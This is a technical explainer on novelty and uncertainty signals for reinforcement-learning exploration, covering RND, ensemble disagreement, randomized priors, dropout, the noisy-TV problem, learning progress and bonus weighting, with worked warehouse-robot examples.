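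The bonus would also fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, because it would then be zero even in places the agent had never been. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was high when it had seen few examples of that digit and fell as the number rose, so ordinary training didn't teach the predictor to copy the target on every input.

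RND also needs careful scaling. The target network cannot adapt to its inputs, so its outputs may barely vary unless observations are normalised. The size of the bonus differs between environments and changes during training, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the spread of the agent's returns. Unlike a pseudo-count, which can be read as a number of visits, an RND score therefore has no natural unit and is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same network.

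The main results come from six Atari games in which points are rare. All three agents in the table used the same learning algorithm, PPO:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model error | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
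| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Burda and colleagues report that RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The earlier record of 3,700 came from pseudo-counts, but it isn't directly comparable because most of the RND runs used 1.97 billion frames, while Bellemare and colleagues had reported their results at 100 million. Comparing RND with the agent without a bonus is fairer, and by that comparison RND clearly helped in three of the six games.

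RND was good at what Burda and colleagues call local exploration, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object. It rarely carried out plans whose reward comes much later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening other doors. The bonus for saving keys was too small to offset that loss.

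### Disagreement between forward models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \big\rVert^2$$

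Here $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $K$ is the number of models.

Suppose the warehouse robot has five models that predict how many seconds an aisle will take. For aisle D, which it has visited once, they predict 40, 45, 55, 70 and 90, with a mean of 60 and a variance of 330. For aisle A, which it has visited 400 times, they predict 41, 42, 42, 42 and 43, with a variance of 0.4. In aisle B, passing forklifts make the true time vary at random between 30 and 70 seconds. After enough trips, all five models predict about 50. Each prediction can still be wrong by up to 20 seconds, and more data won't reduce that error, but the predictions agree, so the bonus is small.

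The bonus has to be the variance of the models' predictions rather than of their errors, because two models that are wrong in opposite directions can make different predictions with equally large errors. When Pathak and colleagues used the variance of the errors as the bonus, the agent did significantly worse.

The formula does not contain the next state, so the agent can calculate its bonus before it acts. It can also calculate how a small change to the action would change the bonus, and adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm, without any reward, to touch objects on a table. After 700 training interactions, about 67% of the arm's actions made contact with new objects, against 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on forward-model error. But the forward-model agent learned by trial and error. In simulation,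 direct adjustment made learning about ten times faster with the same disagreement bonus, so the gap on the real arm can't be attributed to the signal alone. On standard Atari games, where both agents learned by trial and error, disagreement performed about as well as earlier bonuses or slightly better.

An ensemble of full-sized forward models has many more parameters than a single model. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, while the single forward model used for curiosity had 2.65 million, plus 2.21 million for its inverse model.

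*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) lessens this problem with an agent called Plan2Explore. The agent learns a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change. Five small networks use this state to predict the features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the bonus. The agent trains its exploration policy on sequences imagined by the world model, so it can head for places it expects to be novel. Forward-model error, by contrast, can only be measured after the agent has reached a place, when the place is already less novel. A version of Plan2Explore that could look only one step beyond its past experience did worse.

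Sekar and colleagues also explain why variance is reasonable to maximise. They start from the standard formula for epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread of the overall prediction minus the average spread within each model. Their five networks all assume the same fixed amount of noise, so the subtracted term is constant. The remaining term grows as the networks' predictions move apart, and variance is a convenient stand-in for it.

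The Plan2Explore experiments covered 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with only camera images as input. The agent explored without any reward, then received the reward function and trained a policy inside its learned world model, without further interaction with the environment. It almost matched Dreamer, an agent that had received rewards throughout. Dreamer also gathered narrower experience. After training a simulated cheetah to run forward, it did about as badly as random exploration when the task changed to running backward or flipping over, while Plan2Explore handled all of these tasks. More recently, *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from a world model to help a robot collect images that improve its vision.

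### Disagreement about value

An agent may be able to predict exactly what its next move will do and still not know whether the move leads to anything worthwhile. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, therefore built an ensemble of value estimates. They started from DQN and split the last layers of its network into ten *heads*. Each head $k$ makes its own estimate of the action values $Q(s,a)$ and trains towards the target

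$$y_k = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k^{-}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $Q_k^{-}$ is an older copy of the same head. Because a head learns from its own earlier estimates, a high estimate for a distant state can spread back, step by step, to all the states that lead to it.

Bootstrapped DQN explores without a bonus by picking a head at random at the start of each episode and following it until the episode ends. If one head overrates an unexplored loading bay, the robot will sooner or later drive there, and the outcome will correct the estimate. Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of states with the large reward at the far end. Picking a new head at every step failed on long chains, as did following the majority of heads, because the agent has to follow one head long enough to reach the reward.

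The heads also provide two signals: the variance of $Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_{10}(s,a)$, which measures uncertainty about the value of an action, and the share of heads that favour each action, which measures uncertainty about which action is best. Both uncertainties fall with experience because the heads train on the same outcomes. The original plan was to give each head a different sample of the data, but this made little difference on Atari, so all ten heads trained on all the data there. They differed because of their random starting weights and separate targets.

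Across 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, and took less than 20% more running time. In Montezuma's Revenge it found the first key after 20 million frames but failed to learn from it. Osband and colleagues noticed that the heads agreed at crucial moments and differed when the choice hardly mattered. They suggested that this pattern could be valuable where a poorly understood action is dangerous.

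Random starting weights are sometimes not enough. If the agent has never scored a point, every reward in its data is zero, and all ten heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states it has never visited. The ensemble then agrees completely about something on which it has no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by adding an untrainable random network $p_k$ to each member:

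$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + c\,p_k(s,a)$$

Only $f_k$ trains, and it trains so that the *sum* fits the data. The constant $c$ sets how strong the random part is.

For example, let $c$ be 1 and let one member's random network have the weights from the RND example, 0.8 and −0.5. The agent has seen many states with features $(1, 0)$ and received no reward there. Training gives $f_k$ a weight of −0.8 on the first feature, so the sum in those states is zero, which is the correct value. In an unvisited state with features $(0, 1)$, the sum is still −0.5. Another member, with random weights −0.3 and 0.7, gives the same unvisited state a value of 0.7. When that member is in control, the agent goes to that state.

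Squaring −0.5 gives 0.25, which is the RND error for the same observation. Burda and colleagues point out that RND amounts to an ensemble with random priors, in which each output of the network acts as one member and every member tries to predict zero. This is why RND takes little compute and ignores the task's rewards.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, fitting noisy copies of the data together with a random prior produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the beliefs that the data justify. They have no proof for deep networks and offer the linear case as a sanity check.

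Their experiments used a harder chain. The agent has to move right $N$ times in a row, each move right carries a small penalty, and the action for "right" changes from state to state. Random exploration needs around $2^N$ episodes, which is about $10^{18}$ for $N = 60$. With random priors and an ensemble of 20, learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Ensembles without the random priors failed on the larger chains. In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and was penalised for every movement of the cart. Only the agent with priors ever earned a positive reward. Researchers still work on randomised value functions, for example in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026).

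### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout can make a single network imitate an ensemble. Ordinarily, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. *Monte Carlo dropout* also switches units off at random when the network is in use. It runs the same observation through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats the passes as members of an ensemble.

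Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, apply this to a policy network that gives a probability for each action. They run 100 passes per observation with a dropout rate of 20%. Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in pass $i$, and $\bar p(a)$ the average over all $N$ passes. They calculate

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(p_i, \bar p), \qquad D(p_i, \bar p) = \sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

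$$\text{average entropy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln p_i(a)$$

Disagreement, the mean divergence $D$ of each pass's prediction from the average prediction, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Average entropy measures how uncertain each pass's prediction is on its own and estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

The same formulas apply to any ensemble, so two networks and two actions, left and right, can show how they behave. Suppose both networks assign each action a probability of 0.5. The average probabilities are also 0.5, so every ratio in the disagreement formula is 1. Since $\ln 1 = 0$, the disagreement is 0. The entropy of each prediction is $-2 \times 0.5 \ln 0.5 = 0.69$ nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

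Now suppose one network gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1. The average is again 50/50. Each network diverges from it by $1 \times \ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$, so the disagreement is 0.69. Each network has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is also 0.

| | Disagreement | Average entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks say 50/50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Certain of opposite actions | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

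The sums are equal because adding the two formulas always cancels everything except the entropy of the average prediction, and that average is 50/50 in both cases. A *trigger*, the rule that turns a signal into a request for help, therefore can't distinguish ignorance from randomness if it uses only the sum.

Monteiro and colleagues do use the sum, to decide when a game-playing agent should consult a language model. They argue that the agent should seek advice for both kinds of uncertainty, since outside knowledge can fill a gap in experience or break a tie between conflicting cues. This makes sense if advice is easy to get. But a policy may assign equal probabilities to two actions because two routes around a pillar are equally short, and then the robot gains nothing by asking. The agent can keep the two numbers separate without more computation, as it has already calculated both.

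Osband and colleagues (2018) raise a more basic objection to dropout. They prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions is the same whether a network trains on a dataset once or many times over. A gambler should be much less sure of the odds after 5 wins in 10 pulls than after 5,000 in 10,000, but dropout can give the same uncertainty in both cases. Osband and colleagues call their result somewhat contrived, and mention later work that adjusts the dropout rate to the data, though without a guarantee of how quickly this helps.

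The experiments also favour ensembles over dropout. In a small curve-fitting test in the 2016 paper on bootstrapped DQN, dropout gave almost no uncertainty in regions with noisy data. When Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta replaced their ensemble with dropout, their agent did worse on Atari games with randomness in the controls. Monteiro and colleagues argue that precise calibration matters less when the signal only has to cross a threshold. But unfamiliar states must still score higher than familiar ones for a threshold to work, and a signal that ignores the amount of data may not rank them correctly.

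### What each signal is uncertain about

These methods can give opposite answers in the same state because they measure uncertainty about different things.

RND scores only the observation, so repainting aisle A raises the score even though the robot can drive through it as well as before. The score also doesn't depend on the robot's action, so a robot that has always driven forwards through aisle A gets a low score there even when it is about to reverse for the first time.

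Forward models predict the *dynamics*, meaning how the state changes after an action. Their disagreement would be high when the robot first tries to reverse. It could be low in a long, plain corridor that the robot has never followed to the end, because each next metre is easy to predict.

An ensemble of value estimates can register that the end of the corridor is unknown, because its estimates of the value of going there differ. Osband and colleagues (2018) criticise count-based bonuses by showing that, even in a simple linear problem, a bonus based on how often states occur can fail to match the uncertainty about which action yields the most reward.

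Uncertainty about the *best action* is narrower still. The robot may be unsure whether aisle D is worth 0.2 or 0.4, but if aisle A is reliably worth 0.7, every head will rate A highest. The uncertainty about D is then irrelevant if the robot only has to make its next delivery, though a trip to D might be useful if it is still learning.

Some recent systems combine signals. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, measure an image's novelty by a network's error in reconstructing it, and surprise by the error in an ensemble's average prediction of the next state. They use the sum as a bonus and to choose which past experiences the agent trains on again. This sped up learning on five simulated control tasks. They use the ensemble to steady the prediction and ignore the disagreement among its members.

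### Choosing an estimator

The results from 2016 to 2020 don't show how the methods rank, because they came from different learners with very different amounts of data. *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of simulated driving, makes a fairer comparison by training agents with disagreement, forward-model error and RND inside the same world model, with the same features, stored experience and training budget.

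Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared several estimators on digit images, a 3-D maze and Atari games with added noise. They argue that uncertainty estimates eventually stop responding to noise, but need a lot of data first. Their alternative rewards the agent when its forward model's error falls from one update to the next. This signal settled faster than the others, and the agent using it explored more of the maze and scored higher on Atari.

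Forward-model error is only available once the action is over. That is soon enough for an exploration bonus, but too late for a robot that must decide before it moves whether to call someone. All the other signals in the table are available beforehand, although RND measures only the novelty of the robot's current state, not of the action it is about to take.

| Signal | Uncertain about | Data needed | Extra cost | Suited to |
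|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error | Effect of the last action | States and actions | Encoder, inverse model and forward model | Exploration where outcomes are nearly predictable |
| RND | Observation | Observations only | Two networks, one of which trains | Cheap bonus for long training runs; flagging unfamiliar inputs |
| Forward-model disagreement | Effect of a possible action | States and actions | About five forward models, which can be small if they share features | Noisy settings; exploring before the task is known |
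| Value ensemble with random priors | Value and best action | States, actions and rewards | Ten to twenty value heads or networks, each with a fixed random network | Finding distant rewards; doubt about a decision |
| Monte Carlo dropout on a policy | Best action | None beyond the policy's own training data | No extra network, but up to 100 passes per decision | A rough signal for a policy that already exists |

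## Checking that the signal tracks missing knowledge

A good novelty signal is high where the agent could learn something from more experience and low everywhere else, including in places that are merely unpredictable. Many signals are wrongly high in unpredictable places, and the standard example involves a television.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose the warehouse has a screen showing static, and the robot earns an exploration bonus equal to its forward model's error. Nothing in one frame helps predict the next, so the error never falls and the robot stays in front of the screen. This is the *noisy-TV problem*. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is always on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. The remote control is the harder case because it lets the agent produce noise wherever it is.

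If a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability on every frame, a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average, 0.5. Its squared error then stays at 0.25 however many frames it has seen. In an ensemble, each model estimates the average from its own resample of the frames. After $n$ frames, the variance between their predictions is about $0.25/n$, which is 0.025 after ten frames and 0.00025 after a thousand. Pathak and colleagues expected their disagreement bonus to avoid the problem of unpredictable noise because all the models converge to the same mean.

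They also point out that the trap doesn't require true randomness. When a robot arm shakes a bunch of keys, physics determines where each key ends up, but predicting this is so hard that the error stays high. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of ensemble disagreement in learned simulators, makes the more general point that anything a model can't identify from its inputs behaves like noise to that model, even if a model with more information could learn it.

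Whether the signal tracks missing knowledge also depends on the formula used to compute it. In some ensembles, each member predicts a spread of outcomes as well as an average. For these ensembles, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the total spread is a reasonable guide to missing knowledge when every state is equally noisy. When some states are noisier than others, a large total spread may reflect noise instead, but expected information gain still tracks missing knowledge.

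*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several signals on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns are fixed in one half of the grid and redrawn at random on every visit in the other. The agent has 35,000 steps to train a model that predicts a cell's pattern from its position. The table gives the model's remaining error on the fixed patterns, averaged over five runs. A model that had learned nothing and predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

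| Exploration reward | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Model's prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| RND on the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

Prediction error failed completely, as expected. RND's target is deterministic, but that doesn't help when the input is random, because every burst of static is new to the predictor. RND did slightly better than random moves when it was given the position instead. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang note that counts don't reflect whether a cell is learnable, but neither does RND on the position, which did far better than counts. They tested only signals that need a single model, so the table has no entry for ensembles.

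### Rewarding progress instead of error

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions rather than for error. In its simplest form, this *learning progress* is the drop in error on a transition after one training update:

$$\text{learning progress} = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the model's prediction errors on that transition before and after the update. Training on static doesn't lastingly improve the model's predictions, and neither does training on a state it already predicts well, so both should earn almost no reward. However, a small improvement is hard to measure from one noisy observation. On the grid, this version did worse than random moves.

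Bhaskara and Wang's own method starts from the sum of all the improvements on one transition. If the error goes from $e_0$ to $e_1$ to $e_2$ and so on, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \dots + (e_{T-1} - e_T) = e_0 - e_T$$

The total is the present error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. That final error can't be measured in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the errors left just after each update. On the random cells, the critic's estimate was within 5% of the true noise floor by step 400, long before the model had finished learning. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% for an agent given the true floor. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid.

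Hou and colleagues tested a related method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), on a wider range of problems. It also uses two networks. The forward model predicts the next observation, and the agent stores the logarithm of its error, $\varepsilon_t$, each time. At every update, an *error model* $g$ trains on the stored errors, which come from the forward model's previous version. It therefore estimates how large an error the old version would make, on average, in the present situation. The reward is the difference between that estimate and the new version's actual error:

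$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

If the old version of the model typically had a squared error of 0.04 and the new one has 0.01, the reward is $\ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.39$. For static, where the error is 0.25 before and after, the reward is zero. Averaging over past errors matters because comparing with a single earlier version can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something.

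Hou and colleagues describe the reward as rising with information gain, the amount by which new data change the model's beliefs about its parameters, but they prove a somewhat weaker relationship. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. A large gain therefore guarantees a high reward, but a high reward could still come with a small gain.

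The first noise test of LPM used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise needed about 400, and until then it gave the random transition a higher reward. A third method, which rewards distance from states seen earlier in the episode, kept rewarding the random transition throughout the test.

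In a 3-D maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited 1,348 on average across three conditions, about 95 more than the next best method. It visited the most positions when a wall showed static and when standing still produced a random photograph, and slightly fewer than the best method when there was no noise.

Another test used MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The experimenters divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings.

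| Method | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Forward-model error on inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |

The inverse model is meant to filter out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but here the agent's own action caused the noise. Disagreement should in principle have been robust to this noise, yet it lost a third of its coverage, which suggests that the models' predictions of the noise did not converge soon enough. LPM's lead over the ensemble under noise is small compared with the variation between its five runs, and the ensemble explored more without noise.

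On Atari games with and without random photographs, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND took between 40 and 50 million. Its exploration reward faded as the agent exhausted the areas it could reach, then jumped when the agent entered a new region around 20 million steps. This is evidence that LPM finds game rewards sooner than RND, but not that it scores higher after billions of frames.

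Learning progress is a poor signal for calling a human because it is near zero both in an aisle the robot has mastered and in one where its model keeps failing to improve. The robot may need help most in the second aisle.

Hou and colleagues took their idea from research suggesting that people monitor their own learning progress, but people can also get stuck exploring noise. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people clicked through a network of images to find goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. One action led into a region of 50 images with no reward, where two of the three buttons jumped to another of the 50 at random. People whose first goal was worth only 2 francs had reason to keep searching, but their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds. Some who had already found the 4-franc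 goal still explored the random region. A model in which people seek rarely seen images fitted these choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain.

### The alarm environment

A reward can favour the wrong experience even when the agent computes it exactly. Viteri and colleagues prove this for several standard rewards using one small environment. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. It also has a display that shows a digit, which the agent sets by pressing a button, and a colour, which depends on a fair coin. The agent knows how the display works from the start, so it can learn nothing from it. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. *Play* keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring.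 The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record from one could be used to simulate the record the other would have produced. By this criterion, inspection is strictly better than play. An agent that inspected can copy its alarm observations and fill in the display with its own coin flips, but an agent that played can't fill in the startup answer. However long the alarm has been silent, the agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so any rule for guessing the answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its worst-case error is exactly $(1-s)/2$, and further listening doesn't reduce it.

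Three kinds of reward nevertheless favour play.

With a count-based bonus, the agent earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation it has already made $N$ times, so $n$ sightings earn about $2\sqrt{n}$ in total. After inspection, almost every observation is identical because the display is off and the alarm is silent, and the agent earns at most $2\sqrt{H} + 2$ over $H$ steps. In play mode, the display adds other observations, each with its own slowly fading bonus, and the agent can earn at least $2\sqrt{2H-4} - 4$. Over 64 steps, the agent earns at most 18 with inspection and can earn at least 18.3 in play mode. Over 1,000 steps, these bounds are 65 and 85. The bound for play mode is higher over any horizon of 64 steps or more, so every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.

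A surprise reward gives the agent $-\log_2 q$ for an observation to which it gave probability $q$. The startup observation yields two bits on average in either mode. After that, the coin yields one bit each time the display updates in play mode, and a display that is off yields nothing. The alarm is also at least as surprising on average to an agent that skipped inspection, because that agent knows less about it. Play therefore has the higher expected discounted reward for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

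*Empowerment* rewards the agent for how much its actions can influence what it will observe. While the display is on, the agent controls the digit, which is worth one bit at every update. Inspection permanently ends that control, so a policy that maximises empowerment never inspects.

Belief-based rewards do better. The agent assigns a probability to each possible world, here one half to an alarm that never rings, a quarter to one that rings at the first opportunity, an eighth to one that rings at the next, and so on. It earns a reward for changes in these probabilities. Two such rewards are information gain, which is the expected drop in entropy, and Brier gain, which adds up the squared changes. With either reward, the agent chooses to inspect for any finite horizon and any discount factor below 1. But if it adds up rewards forever without discounting, every policy ties, because listening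 eventually yields the same two bits of information as inspecting.

Viteri and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, any strict improvement in exploration earns strictly more of such a reward. In the basic case, there must be finitely many possible worlds, each with a prior probability above zero. The total reward must equal the change in a single score of the agent's beliefs, and that score must be strictly convex, which means roughly that it always rises when beliefs become more informative. The result extends to infinitely many worlds if the set is also *compact*, so that worlds can't get closer and closer to one that is missing from the set. The alarm example violates this condition because machines that ring later and later approach one that is supposed to ring but never does, and that machine is not in the set.

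The condition on the total reward rules out some natural choices of reward, such as the sum of absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Suppose four bits describe sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once and earns $15/8$, or 1.875. Another reveals three of the bits one at a time and never the fourth. Each of these steps halves the set of possible worlds and earns 1, for a total of 3 without discounting, so the agent earns more for learning less. Information gain avoids this mistake because it gives 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one.

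Ensemble disagreement approximates expected information gain, so it should behave like the belief-based rewards to the extent that its models represent the real possibilities. The proofs don't cover learning-progress rewards like LPM's. Viteri and colleagues give a narrower counterexample for a related reward, improvement in compressing past observations. It works only if the compressor isn't given the set of possible worlds.

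Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, but no algorithm can compute it for every policy. Simplified versions can be computed for short interactions. In 22 small planning problems, one of these versions beat Brier gain in 18, tied in two and lost in two. However, they designed the comparison after looking at the problems, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier gain, so there is little reason yet to prefer the new score in practice.

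These theorems show which behaviour is optimal under each reward, but not whether a learning algorithm will find it. An agent in training may start the machine thousands of times, sometimes inspecting by accident, and never learn the policy that maximises its reward.

### When the estimator forgets

A signal that is accurate early in training can become inaccurate later. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows this for RND in the Atari game Jamesbond. Every episode opens with the same screen, yet the bonus for that screen kept rising during training. As the agent learned to survive longer, the predictor received more updates on later scenes before the opening screen appeared again, and it lost what it had learned about that screen. In a small grid world, the bonus at the starting point fell when every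 episode lasted 200 steps and rose when episodes gradually became longer.

To measure the harm from forgetting, Hwang and colleagues gave an agent exact visit counts in a task that required it to get through six connected rooms. With perfect memory, the agent reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When every count shrank by 0.1% per iteration, the reward was almost zero. The loss compounds, so a state the agent hasn't visited for 1,000 iterations keeps only $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, of its count.

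One remedy is to store old states with the target network's outputs and keep training the predictor on them, as *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) does. Hwang and colleagues instead start a new predictor whenever the bonus jumps, and bring back the old one when the agent returns to a similar scene. This improved scores in games whose scenes vary widely.

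*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that RND's predictor may also eventually generalise so well that the bonus disappears even for new states. A robot that compares the bonus with a fixed threshold would then stop calling its supervisor for help, whereas forgetting would make it call about aisles it knows well.

### Four tests before relying on a signal

A builder can check for most of these faults before connecting the signal to a bonus or a request for help.

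| Test | Reading from a sound signal | Reading that shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one state many times | Falls and stays low | Stays flat, or rises again when training moves on |
| Feed pure noise | Falls to about the level of a familiar state | Levels off well above it |
| Leave a known region out of training | Clearly higher there than in the other regions | Much the same in both |
| Make a small change that matters to the task | Rises more than for a large, harmless change | Barely moves, or rises more for the harmless change |

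The repetition test should keep the total amount of training constant, because more training of any kind can lower a prediction error. Burda and colleagues did this when they tested RND on handwritten digits. In the warehouse, each run would have 2,000 training trips, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 of them going through aisle D. Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed dropout rate may fail this test, because the spread of its predictions doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate. After the test, the builder should train on the other aisles for a while and measure the signal in aisle D again to check for forgetting.

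The noise test needs several kinds of noise. A signal that is unaffected by a flickering screen may still fail when the agent's own action triggers the flicker, as the inverse-model features did in MountainCar. Noise should also be stronger in some places than in others, because a signal that measures total spread can pass when the noise is the same everywhere. The test should measure how quickly the signal falls, since an agent with a limited training budget may use much of it exploring noise before the signal fades.

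The builder could hold out aisle C during training, then compare readings from C with readings from new trips through A and B. A simple score is how often a random reading from C exceeds a random reading from A or B. A score of 50% means the signal separates C from A and B no better than chance. An ensemble that has never received a reward may fail this way, because its members can all predict zero everywhere.

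A stricter test on the same data is whether higher readings go with larger errors. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with five models. Near the training data, the correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.678. On data from random behaviour it was 0.027, so the signal no longer separated large errors from small ones. Adding a separate score for distance from the training data improved the ranking of errors overall. A signal can therefore look well calibrated near the training data but be uninformative in unfamiliar situations, where a robot would need it to decide whether to ask for help.

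The last test compares how strongly the signal reacts to two changes in the robot's camera image. Dimming the lights alters every pixel but hardly affects the robot's driving, while a person standing at the far end of the aisle alters only a few pixels but matters more. A signal that reacts more to the lights is measuring visual difference rather than missing knowledge. If the signal is computed from features that leave out the person, it won't react to the person at all.

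The change also has to affect the estimator's inputs. In some of the tests in *Nothing to Disagree About*, the ensemble received only the first image and the list of planned actions. A change partway through altered what happened but neither input, so the predictions and their disagreement stayed exactly the same. Likewise, if the robot's camera can't show that the floor is wet, the robot needs a sensor for wheel slip before any novelty signal can register the difference.

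## Weighing exploration against known rewards

An agent can use a novelty signal as an exploration bonus by adding it to the reward for its task. Most methods train the agent on a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r + \beta b$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $b$ is the exploration bonus. The bonus weight $\beta$ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to reach an unfamiliar state. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent ignores novelty. The weight also converts the bonus into units of task reward, so if deliveries earned between 0 and 100 instead of between 0 and 1, $\beta$ would have to be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

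### Choosing the bonus weight

Suppose the warehouse robot scores each aisle by its estimated reward plus $\beta/\sqrt{\text{visits}}$ and takes the aisle with the highest score.

| Aisle | Visits | Estimate | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| B | 100 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C | 16 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
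| D | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

The robot stays in aisle A at $\beta = 0.1$, or at any $\beta$ below about 0.42. If a pallet happened to block aisle D on its only trip there, the robot will never go back to learn whether the aisle is usually clear.

At $\beta = 0.5$, aisle D scores 0.80 and aisle A scores 0.725, so the robot visits D again. If that trip earns 0.30, D's bonus falls to $0.5/\sqrt{2} = 0.35$ and its score to 0.65, and the robot goes back to A. If the trip earns more than 0.44, D still has the higher score and the robot stays with it.

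At $\beta = 1$ the robot needs four more poor trips before D's score falls to $0.30 + 1/\sqrt{5} = 0.747$, just below the other three aisles' score of 0.75. Each trip earns 0.40 less than a trip down aisle A, so the robot loses 1.6 in reward by checking D, compared with 0.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. The extra trips give it a more reliable estimate of D's reward.

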